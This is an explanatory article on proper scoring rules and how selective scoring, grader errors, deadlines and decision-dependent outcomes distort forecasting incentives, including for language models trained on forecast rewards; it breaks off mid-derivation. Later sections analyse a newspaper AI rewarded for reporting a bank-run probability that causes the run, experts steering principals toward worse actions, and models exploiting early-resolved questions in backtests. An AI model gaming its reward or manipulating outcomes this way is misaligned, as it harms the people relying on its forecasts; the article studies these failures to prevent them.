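# Proper scoring rules when only some forecasts are scored or the grader makes mistakes

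## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and what it assumes

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a probability forecast against what later happened. Meteorologists use these scores to check their forecasts, tournament organizers use them to rank entrants, and developers now use them as rewards when training language models to state probabilities. A rule is *proper* if forecasters can maximize their expected score by stating the probability they believe.

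The idea of a proper scoring rule grew out of paying for weather forecasts. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) recalled his 1956 paper about a weatherman whose pay depended on the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The first problem was to motivate him "so that he will tell you his actual subjective probabilities". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find the same idea in a 1952 article by the statistician I. J. Good and trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the rules became a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

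### The payment and the best report

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer. The forecaster holds some probability p that the answer is yes; this is its belief. The probability it states is its report, r, and nothing forces r to equal p. The outcome y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. A payer then hands over S(r, y). Beforehand, the forecaster expects to receive

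p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

The rule S is proper if, for every p, reporting r = p maximizes the forecaster's expected score. It is strictly proper if r = p is the only report that does so. The difference matters because a rule that always gives the same score is proper, even though it gives the forecaster no reason to report p.

Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the payer deducts the distance between report and outcome from 1, so that S = 1 − |r − y|. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from a report of 1. Under this rule, anyone who thinks yes is more likely than no maximizes their expected score by reporting 1.

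Squaring the distance cures this. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, appears here as S = 1 − (r − y)², so that higher is better. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, use the same form, though much of the literature works with the loss (r − y)², where lower is better. Multiplying out the expectation gives

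p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term contains the report. It is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so reporting the true belief gives the highest expected score, and a report that differs from the belief by d lowers the expected score by d². A forecaster that believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects a score of 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. If it reports 0.9 instead, it scores 0.99 on a yes and 0.19 on a no, for an expected score of 0.75, which is lower by 0.2² = 0.04.

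Small misreports therefore reduce the expected payment very little. A report that is off by 0.05 reduces it by 0.0025, or 0.25% of the full scale. Suppose the forecaster also earns a bonus of b · r because clients like to hear high numbers. Its best report is now p + b/2, so if b = 0.1, a bonus of at most 0.1 moves the report by 0.05. The guarantee is exact, but the expected payment changes so little near its peak that a modest flaw in how the payer applies the rule can shift reports noticeably.

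The other common rule is the logarithmic rule, which gives S = ln r on a yes and S = ln(1 − r) on a no. In the first version of their report, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) credit it to Good. Setting the derivative of the expected score, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), to zero again gives r = p. A misreport lowers the expected score by p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which depends on more than the distance between r and p. For a belief of 0.7, the expected loss is about 0.154 for a report of 0.9 and about 0.082 for a report of 0.5, while under the Brier rule it is 0.04 for either. A report of 1 followed by a no scores minus infinity, so users usually cap reports just short of 0 and 1. As Gneiting and Raftery recount, Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that if the expected loss is always the same for believing p and reporting q as for believing q and reporting p, then on a yes-or-no question it must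 be proportional to (p − q)², as it is under the Brier rule.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the forecaster receives S(r, 1) with probability p and S(r, 0) with probability 1 − p. This is true of a real forecaster only under several conditions, which papers on scoring rules often don't state.

The payer has to score every forecast, or choose which ones to score without regard to the report or the outcome. A payer who scores only striking forecasts, or only those where something visibly happened, breaks this condition.

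The forecaster must also be unable to affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, and Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the payer. They give a stylised example in which the assumption fails and no forecast can be correct. If the forecast probability of high Covid-19 cases is above one half, the government imposes distancing, which keeps cases low. Otherwise it does nothing, and cases climb.

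The derivation also uses the true outcome y, but the payer has only a verdict z, recorded by a person or program that this reference calls the grader. In *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth*, Renooij observes that existing scores assume an observer can establish the outcome with certainty. She gives the prognosis of a disease as a case where nobody can, because until the patient dies, doctors have only test results, which can be wrong.

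The guarantee holds only if payment is worth the same to the forecaster whenever it arrives. A forecaster who prefers to be paid sooner will care how long a question takes to resolve, and many questions can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until the deadline.

Finally, the forecaster has to care only about maximising their expected score. Someone who dislikes risk will shade reports towards the middle to narrow the gap between the two possible payments. A contest with a single prize can push reports towards the extremes. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes 0.8 and one who believes 0.9, with the prize going to the better score. If both report honestly, the one who believes 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. If she instead reports something above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which raises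 her chance of winning to 0.8. They also quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball contest on the data-science site Kaggle, who said he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions and then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. The following sections assume a forecaster who only maximises expected score.

### The constant-weight lemma

Most of these conditions come down to one small result. Suppose the payer multiplies the score by a weight w. The weight might be the chance of scoring the forecast at all, or a discount for late payment, or just a change of currency. If w is positive and depends on neither the report nor the outcome, the forecaster expects

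p · w · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · w · S(r, 0) = w · [p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)].

The bracket is the original expectation, and multiplying a function by a positive constant does not change where its maximum occurs. So w · S is proper if S is proper, and strictly proper if S is strictly proper. The payer can also add any amount k(y) that depends only on the outcome, because its expectation, p · k(1) + (1 − p) · k(0), does not depend on r. Dawid (2007) gives the general version of both facts in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*.

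The weight in the lemma can vary between questions, be unknown to the forecaster, or be random, provided that its average is the same whether the answer is yes or no and whatever the forecaster reports. Scoring one forecast in ten by lottery therefore keeps the incentive to report honestly, although it cuts the expected loss from any misreport to a tenth.

If w varies with y or r, it no longer factors out of the expected score. A weight that differs between yes and no outcomes affects the best report in the same way as a change in the forecaster's belief. A weight that varies with the report gives the forecaster a reason to influence the weight as well as to be accurate. Adding a constant to the scoring rule can then change the forecaster's incentives. If unscored forecasts receive zero, a forecaster gains from being scored under 1 − (r − y)² and loses from it under −(r − y)², though the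 two rules are equivalent when scoring is certain. When the grader can make mistakes, the verdict z replaces y in the score, and the best report is the probability that the grader will write "yes". If the forecaster can influence the event through the report, p itself changes with r.

Violations occur in ordinary practice. Weather services often quote a skill score, which is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. The divisor depends on what the weather did, so dividing by it weights the score differently for different outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are in general improper even when the underlying score is proper. They report that Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Witkowski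 and colleagues faced the same problem when they wanted several forecasters' scores to sum to 1. Dividing each score by the total undermines the incentive to report honestly, because the total can differ between outcomes. Subtracting the average of the other forecasters' scores preserves that incentive, because a forecaster's own report doesn't affect the amount subtracted from their score.

### Rewards in place of payments

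When a developer trains a language model to forecast, the score is the reward. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and each answer ends in a probability. The training program scores the answers against the outcome and adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The parallel with payment is loose. A weatherman can work out which report pays best, but a language model need not make any such calculation or contain any representation of the score. Renooij made a similar remark about non-human forecasters in general. The reward acts on the model from outside, through many small adjustments. It is also unclear whether a model has beliefs in the sense that a person does.

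The algebra does not require the model to have a belief. Suppose a model cannot tell a set of questions apart, and a share f of them resolve yes. If it reports r on every one, its average Brier reward is 1 − f(1 − f) − (r − f)², which is the earlier formula with a frequency in place of a belief. Training that raises average reward moves r towards f. A weight that depends on the outcome can therefore move r away from f even if the model does not represent that weight.

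The training method can introduce such a weight by itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, takes the rewards of all answers to one question, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. All answers in the group face the same outcome. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that subtracting the mean is harmless, because it only shrinks the expected adjustment by a constant factor. But the standard deviation usually differs between a yes and a no, so dividing by it changes the probability that training aims at. Applying their formula for large groups to the logarithmic rule shows that if the true probability is 0.7 and the model's reports cluster tightly around it, training aims at about 0.84. The target moves further from 0.7 as the reports follow it.

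Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already observed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with a known rate of yes answers, and trained a minimal model on the logarithmic score. Its calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) was 0.002 without the division and 0.239 with it. With the division, the reported probabilities moved to the limits of the permitted range, 0.01 and 0.99. Accuracy, counting any report above one half as a yes, was 75% either way, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments. Its calibration error was 0.036 without the division and 0.292 with it.

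### Different proper rules, different forecasters

Even in a clean setup, propriety determines only where the expected score peaks, not how steeply it falls on either side. That steepness affects the outcome of a training run of limited length.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested how much this matters. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. An external resolver assigned the outcomes without seeing the forecasts, and the researchers excluded questions without a clear answer. They subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation. Every run used the same model, data and number of training steps, and the researchers varied only the reward, using five strictly proper rules.

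Besides the Brier and logarithmic rules, they used the spherical rule and two rules from the beta family. The spherical rule divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²). The beta rules concentrate the penalty for misreporting on a chosen part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) puts most of the penalty on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it on probabilities near one half. The Brier score is reported as the loss (r − y)².

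| Training reward | Brier loss (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 2,692 |
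| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 663 |

All five rewards improved on the original model's Brier loss, but Beta(8,8), although strictly proper, barely improved its calibration. This may be because the rule is almost flat well below one half, where many good forecasts lie, since only about 28% of the questions resolved yes. A forecaster who believes 0.05 and reports 0.15 lowers its expected score by 0.01 under the Brier rule, but by only about 0.00005 under Beta(8,8), whose full range is half as wide.

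The smaller gaps in the table are less reliable because each row comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier conditions three times each, the order on Brier loss reversed, with the log-trained models averaging 0.1651 and the Brier-trained models 0.1662. The log-trained models still had lower calibration error, at 0.043 against 0.066. In a statistical breakdown of the errors from the repeated runs, the Brier-trained models drew more usable information from the news they read, while the log-trained models had less systematic bias and less random scatter in their forecasts.

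## When the outcome decides which forecasts are scored

Suppose a payer scores a forecast with probability w1 if the answer turns out to be yes and with probability w0 if it turns out to be no, and pays nothing for the rest. The forecaster then expects

p · w1 · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · w0 · S(r, 0).

Dividing this by w1·p + w0·(1 − p), which does not contain the report, leaves the maximum where it was. What remains is the ordinary expected score of a forecaster who believes

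r* = w1·p / (w1·p + w0·(1 − p)),

so under a strictly proper rule the best report is r*. By Bayes' rule, r* is also the probability of a yes given that the payer scores the forecast. In terms of odds, the selection multiplies the forecaster's odds on yes by w1/w0.

Suppose a forecaster correctly believes p = 0.1 on each of 1,000 questions, with w1 = 1 and w0 = 0.1. The payer scores all of the roughly 100 questions that resolve yes and about 90 of the 900 that resolve no. Since 100 of the 190 scored questions resolved yes, the best report is about 0.53. Under the Brier rule, a report of 0.1 earns an average of 0.57 on the scored questions, while a report of 0.53 earns 0.75. If all 1,000 questions were scored, the honest report would average 0.91 and the report of 0.53 would average 0.73.

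*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) traces the general result to a 1982 lemma by the statistician Dennis Lindley and shows that forecasters who discount late payments apply such weights themselves. If the payer never scores a forecast when the outcome is no, then w0 = 0 and the best report is 1 for any belief above zero.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Public judgment of forecasters often comes close to that extreme. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) collected headlines of the press revisiting old forecasts after a financial crisis, a storm or an earthquake. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each, after a trial over the failure to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.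 If only disasters prompt a review, forecasters do best by predicting disaster every time, and a skilled forecaster who gives rare events low probabilities looks incompetent whenever one occurs. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

They demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and random noise with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and the spread of the noise, while the "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution of outcomes. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 (two and a half standard deviations of the outcome) to every forecast.

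Both measures in the table are losses, so lower is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier loss for the question "will the outcome be at most z?", integrated over all thresholds z. The logarithmic loss is the negative logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the outcome.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, top 5% of outcomes |
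|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

On the top 5% of outcomes, the extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster on both measures. Those outcomes average about 2.1, but only about a third of that was predictable, so the perfect forecaster's central forecast averages 0.7, which is 1.4 too low. The extremist's is 1.1 too high. This reversal depends on noise. When the predictable part accounted for most of the variation, the perfect forecaster scored better on the extreme cases too.

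Real data gave a similar reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation over every quarter from early 1985 to mid-2011. Over all quarters, the best model had coefficients and volatility that could drift over time. Its CRPS for growth one quarter ahead was 0.292, against 0.330 for a simpler model with fixed coefficients and volatility. When they scored only the quarters with the weakest growth, about a tenth of the total, the simpler model came first, narrowly at one quarter ahead (0.654 against 0.659) and more clearly at four (0.870 against 0.970). About ten quarters is a small sample, but the inflation results also look wrong. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast better four quarters ahead than one.

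Lerch and colleagues also cite a 2010 analysis by Denrell and Fang of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. The economists who did better on extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall.

### Grouping by forecast or by outcome

An evaluator who wants to look at extremes can sort the cases by forecast or by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses a supermarket's sales forecasts to explain why only sorting by forecast is safe.

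Suppose half the items in the shop sell one unit a day on average and the other half sell five, with ordinary random variation, and each item's forecast equals its average. If we group the items by forecast, average sales in each group match the forecast. If we group them by sales, the forecasts look biased. Nearly every item that sold eight units had a forecast of five, so the forecasts look too low for the best sellers. Every item that sold nothing had a forecast above zero, so the forecasts look too high for the worst sellers. This happens even though the forecasts are correct, because grouping by sales tends to select items that happened to sell more or less than their average that day.

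Calibration means that a tenth of the events with a forecast of 0.1 occur. Calibration alone doesn't determine the average forecast for events that did occur, which also depends on the mix of cases. Tichy points out that a small dealer who sells ten luxury cars in a day has probably sold more than forecast, while a supermarket that sells ten bottles of orange juice has probably sold fewer.

### Proper rules that concentrate on extremes

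A payer who cares mainly about floods can reward good flood forecasts without waiting for a flood. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, keeps every case and weights the thresholds instead:

∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here y is a measured quantity such as a river level, F(z) is the forecast probability that y will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The payer fixes the weight w(z) in advance, for instance at 1 above flood level and 0 below. Each threshold is then a yes-or-no question whose weight doesn't depend on the answer, so the constant-weight lemma applies to each one and the total is proper. On a dry day, a forecaster still loses points for any probability placed above flood level. When Lerch and colleagues put all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, where the top 5% of outcomes began, the perfect forecaster's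 loss was 0.018, the unconditional forecaster's 0.019 and the extremist's 0.575.

The censored likelihood score, which Diks and colleagues proposed in 2011, applies the same idea to the logarithmic loss. If the outcome y lies beyond the threshold, the loss is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density. Otherwise the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes short of the threshold. To minimize the expected loss, a forecaster must therefore get both the shape of the tail and its total probability right.

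Diks and colleagues also proposed the conditional likelihood score, which counts only the extreme cases and is still proper. It divides the forecast density by the forecast's own tail probability before taking the logarithm, so a forecaster gains nothing by inflating the tail. But the forecaster also has no reason to report the tail probability honestly. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) describes a fix by Holzmann and Klar, who add an ordinary proper score for whether the extreme event occurred. If the added score is logarithmic, the sum is the censored likelihood score.

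Focusing on the tail has a statistical drawback. If no outcome in the sample crosses the threshold, the forecast with the least probability beyond it gets the best score, even when the true distribution has a heavy tail. In further simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on weighted rules did not consistently beat unweighted ones at identifying the better of two forecasts. In response, *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argued that weighted rules help an evaluator who cares about only one region, because a forecast can be good there and poor elsewhere.

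The choice of rule affects a current dispute over whether AI weather models can forecast record-breaking events. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that physics-based models forecast these events better, after scoring forecasts only where a record occurred. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, using forecasts from 708 start times in 2022. The physics-based model generally scored better when only observed records were counted. The paper then applied a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) had developed this type of rule for single-number forecasts. The physics-based model did considerably worse under this rule than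 all three AI models at longer lead times.

The models make different mistakes. The physics-based model forecast 1.52 times as many heat records as occurred and missed 47% of the real ones. The AI model Aurora forecast 0.38 times as many as occurred and missed 73%. Biegert and colleagues note that the weighted rule can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, so it is not neutral between the two models. It also arguably favours models trained on squared error. Probability forecasts avoid part of this problem. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), the AI model WeatherNext2 beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts at 5,778 weather stations, improving the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours.

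### Questions that can settle early only one way

Deadlines can make the outcome affect which forecasts are scored, even if nobody seeks out dramatic cases. A question such as "Will a major earthquake strike this region by 2030?" cannot resolve no until the deadline, so any question of this kind that resolves earlier resolves yes.

Suppose a platform opens 1,000 questions with a one-year deadline and 4,000 with a four-year deadline. Each has a 20% chance of resolving yes, and an event that resolves a question yes is equally likely to happen at any time before the deadline. After one year, the short questions have produced 200 yeses and 800 noes. The long questions have produced 200 yeses, a quarter of their eventual 800, and no noes. Yeses make up 400 of the 1,200 settled questions, or 33%. The formula gives the same figure, with w1 = 400/1,000 and w0 = 800/4,000. A language model trained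 on the settled questions without seeing the deadlines would move towards reporting 0.33. If it could see the deadlines, it would learn to report 0.2 on short questions and 1 on long ones.

The direction of the bias depends on how the question is worded. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which could settle early only as a no. Hoga and Lehmann note that a question about whether a particular person will succeed a chief executive can settle early either way, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

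In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. Until the last deadline had passed, the settled events occurred more often than the forecaster predicted. Lehmann then examined 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines still to come, but including them raised the share that resolved yes at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record.

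The same bias can distort conclusions about the world. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions that asked for the date of some development in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. Because slow developments were less likely to have resolved yet, this doesn't by itself show that AI was moving faster than forecasters expected. The author therefore checked how many of the 41 questions the Metaculus community had expected to resolve by then.

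### Backtests and training sets for language models

Researchers often backtest language-model forecasters by giving them only information from before some past date, then asking about events between that date and the present. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The traveller already knows the answer, so it must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040.

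Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. If a model's average Brier loss on such questions would otherwise be 0.2, answering them correctly with certainty lowers its overall loss by 0.0076 in the first dataset and 0.02 in the second. Both reductions are larger than the gaps between most of the training rewards that Turtel and colleagues compared, so if only some models exploit this leak, it could change the ranking of models with scores that close. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that the leak inflated any published result.

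Questions written afterwards from news articles have a related bias, because the news mostly reports things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Few people would have thought to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this dataset, without giving it any news. It answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting platform, the same method was right only 55% and 59% of the time, respectively.

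Later datasets show ways to avoid these problems. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports on 1,499 generated questions that its pipeline resolved as a complete batch, so questions that resolved no were kept. Of these questions, 29.1% resolved yes, 70.6% resolved no, and the resolver annulled the rest. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a forecaster whose synthetic training questions resolve three to seven days after the forecast, which leaves little time for early yes resolutions to accumulate. However, skill at such short range may not carry over to longer horizons.

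The developers of that forecaster also chose example forecasts for the first stage of training whether or not they proved correct. Keeping only the correct ones would have taught the forecaster to be overconfident, because a forecast of 0.7 would then appear in the training data only when the event happened.

For questions with longer deadlines, Lehmann recommends keeping a question only if its scheduled resolution date has passed, regardless of when it settled. The deadline doesn't depend on the outcome, so the best report is still p under this rule. In the example with 5,000 questions, the rule keeps the 1,000 short ones and drops the 200 early yeses. The wait is a serious drawback for very long forecasts. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, and nobody can evaluate them fully until 2038.

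Lehmann prefers to ask for a probability distribution over dates, because an evaluator can then score the part that has already elapsed. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, tested this on 10,000 simulated products with an average life of six months. The best forecaster knew everything about each product's lifetime except a final random stretch, which averaged one month. A pessimist had the same information but thought that stretch averaged half a month. After four months, 21% of the products had failed, and on those alone the pessimist had the better (lower) CRPS, 0.237 against 0.315. The threshold-weighted CRPS also counts products that are still working, and scores each forecast only up to a cut-off date. With the cut-off at six months, the best forecaster scored 0.232 and the pessimist 0.275.

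### Confirming tests in medicine

Doctors often confirm a diagnosis with a test that is too invasive or expensive to give to everyone. A patient with suspected heart disease might first take an exercise test and then, if the result is positive, have an angiogram, which shows the arteries but requires a catheter. Judging the exercise test only by patients who had the angiogram introduces verification bias.

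Suppose 1,000 patients take the exercise test and 100 of them have the disease. The test detects 80% of the sick patients and clears 90% of the healthy ones. Doctors then send everyone who tests positive, and a random tenth of the others, for an angiogram.

| Exercise test result | Sick | Healthy | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, all patients | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Negative, all patients | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
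| Positive, angiogram done | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Negative, angiogram done | 2 | 81 | 2.4% |

Among patients who had an angiogram, the exercise test seems to detect 80 of 82 sick patients (98%) and to clear only 81 of 171 healthy ones (47%). Both rates are calculated within outcome groups, and both are badly wrong. The share of patients who are sick at each test result is correct, because doctors chose whom to send for an angiogram based only on the test result. An analyst who knows that only a tenth of the patients with negative tests had an angiogram can count each of those who did ten times and recover the true rates.

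Selection on the outcome is more damaging. Suppose some patients with a negative result come back with chest pain, so that half of the 20 sick patients have an angiogram, but still only a tenth of the 810 healthy ones do. Then 10 of the 91 confirmed cases are sick, or 11%, compared with a true share of 2.4%. A risk model trained on the confirmed cases would learn to report 0.11 for these patients, which matches the formula with w1 = 0.5 and w0 = 0.1. In a real clinic both kinds of selection occur together, because doctors also act on symptoms the first test doesn't capture.

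Choosing which forecasts to score based only on what was reported does not distort an honest forecaster's record. But a forecaster who knows how the selection works can change the reports to influence which cases are scored.

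## When the forecast decides which outcome is observed

People often ask for forecasts to help them make a decision. An expert forecasts how likely each option is to succeed, the decision-maker picks one, and nobody learns how the others would have turned out. The forecasts therefore determine which of them can be scored.

Suppose a principal must choose between actions A and B and cares only about success. An expert reports a probability of success for each action. The principal takes the action with the higher reported probability, sees whether it succeeds, and pays the expert the Brier score for that report alone. The expert believes that A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1.

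If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the principal takes A and the expert expects a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the expert instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the principal takes B and the expert expects a score of 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The expert gains 0.16 by steering the principal to an action that is a fifth as likely to succeed.

The false report doesn't lower the expert's score, because nobody ever tests it. Over 1,000 such decisions, the principal would get about 100 successes instead of 500, yet the expert's record would look excellent. Every scored forecast would be 0.1, about a tenth of those actions would succeed, and the expert's average score would be 0.91. An honest expert advising on the same decisions would average 0.75.

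An honest forecast of probability p has an expected score of 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/2. If A is the better action, the expected score for B minus the expected score for A is (pA − pB)(1 − pA − pB), so the expert prefers B whenever the two probabilities sum to less than 1. The risk of dishonest forecasts is therefore greatest when every action is unlikely to succeed. If the probabilities sum to more than 1, the better action also has the more predictable outcome, and honest reporting gives the highest expected score. The constant-weight lemma does not apply because the weight on each forecast is 1 or 0 depending on the reports.

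These problems do not arise if the payer can see everything it needs for scoring, whichever action the principal takes. Whether it rains does not depend on whether anyone carries an umbrella, so a payer can score advice about umbrellas even when nobody follows it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score of this kind that values the recommended action against an outcome the decision does not affect. It also notes that this reasoning fails when the principal always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action.

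### What Othman and Sandholm proved

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described the problem in 2010, with an example in which option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.25. Hudson works through this example under the logarithmic rule in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). Honest reports lead to A being chosen and an expected score of −0.69, but the forecaster can raise that to −0.56 by reporting 0.2 for A, so that B is chosen instead.

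Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives a single expert the right incentives when the principal always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so a report of 0.7 followed by success scores the same as a report of 0.3 followed by failure. They required that the expert do strictly best by being honest about the action taken, with the principal taking the right one, and gain nothing by lying about the other actions. They did not require a strict incentive for honesty about those other actions, which would be impossible because the reports on them are never scored.

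On a yes-or-no question, symmetry is enough to cause this problem. Under any strictly proper rule, an honest expert's expected score is a strictly convex function of the probability p. If the rule is also symmetric, the expected score is lowest at p = 1/2, so the expert would rather forecast a certain failure than an even chance of success.

The premises also suggest ways to avoid the result. A principal can pay more for success, consult several experts, score the forecasts against something other than the action's outcome, or sometimes choose an action with a worse forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), found that a strict incentive to be honest about every action requires giving each action some chance of being chosen, and that payments must compensate for how small that chance was.

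All these results assume that the expert cares about the score and not about the decision. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers AI agents whose reports determine what they are allowed to do. If an agent has a stake in the decision, randomising no longer fixes the incentive problem the way it does for an indifferent expert.

### Influence over the event, and over which question resolves

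The stylised Covid-19 example from the first section has a different flaw: no forecast can be correct. Under the Brier rule the best report is exactly 0.5, the highest forecast that does not trigger distancing. Cases then climb for certain, and the forecaster scores 0.75.

Boeken and colleagues remove this flaw by asking for two conditional forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Cases will be low with distancing and high without it, whatever the forecaster reports, so the government can compare the two forecasts and impose distancing. The forecaster has no reason to lie in this example, because both outcomes are certain and either forecast would earn a score of 1. But if cases were harder to predict under one policy, the forecaster could gain by steering the government towards the other, because only the forecast for the chosen policy is scored.

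They work only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. If people stay at home because they read an alarming forecast, conditioning on government policy is not enough. Hudson gives the example of a professor choosing a restaurant for lunch. A forecast that the professor will dislike the meal at one restaurant might lead to a cheaper order there, which changes the meal. The remedy is to list actions in more detail, down to individual dishes. Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed to search such a list grows only with the logarithm of its length, so 1,000 options take about ten comparisons.

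Sometimes there is no action to condition on, as when a newspaper publishes a forecast to thousands of readers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this case. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability of the event once the forecast is public. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and a forecast of r makes the probability of a run

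f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The three honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An AI that maximised its Brier score would instead report 1, which makes a run 94.6% likely and gives an expected score of 0.946, compared with 0.91 for the honest report of 0.1. The scoring rule thus rewards the AI both for causing a bank run and for overstating its probability.

The size of the misstatement follows from setting the derivative of the expected score to zero. Under the Brier rule, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

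r − f(r) = f′(r) · (r − ½).

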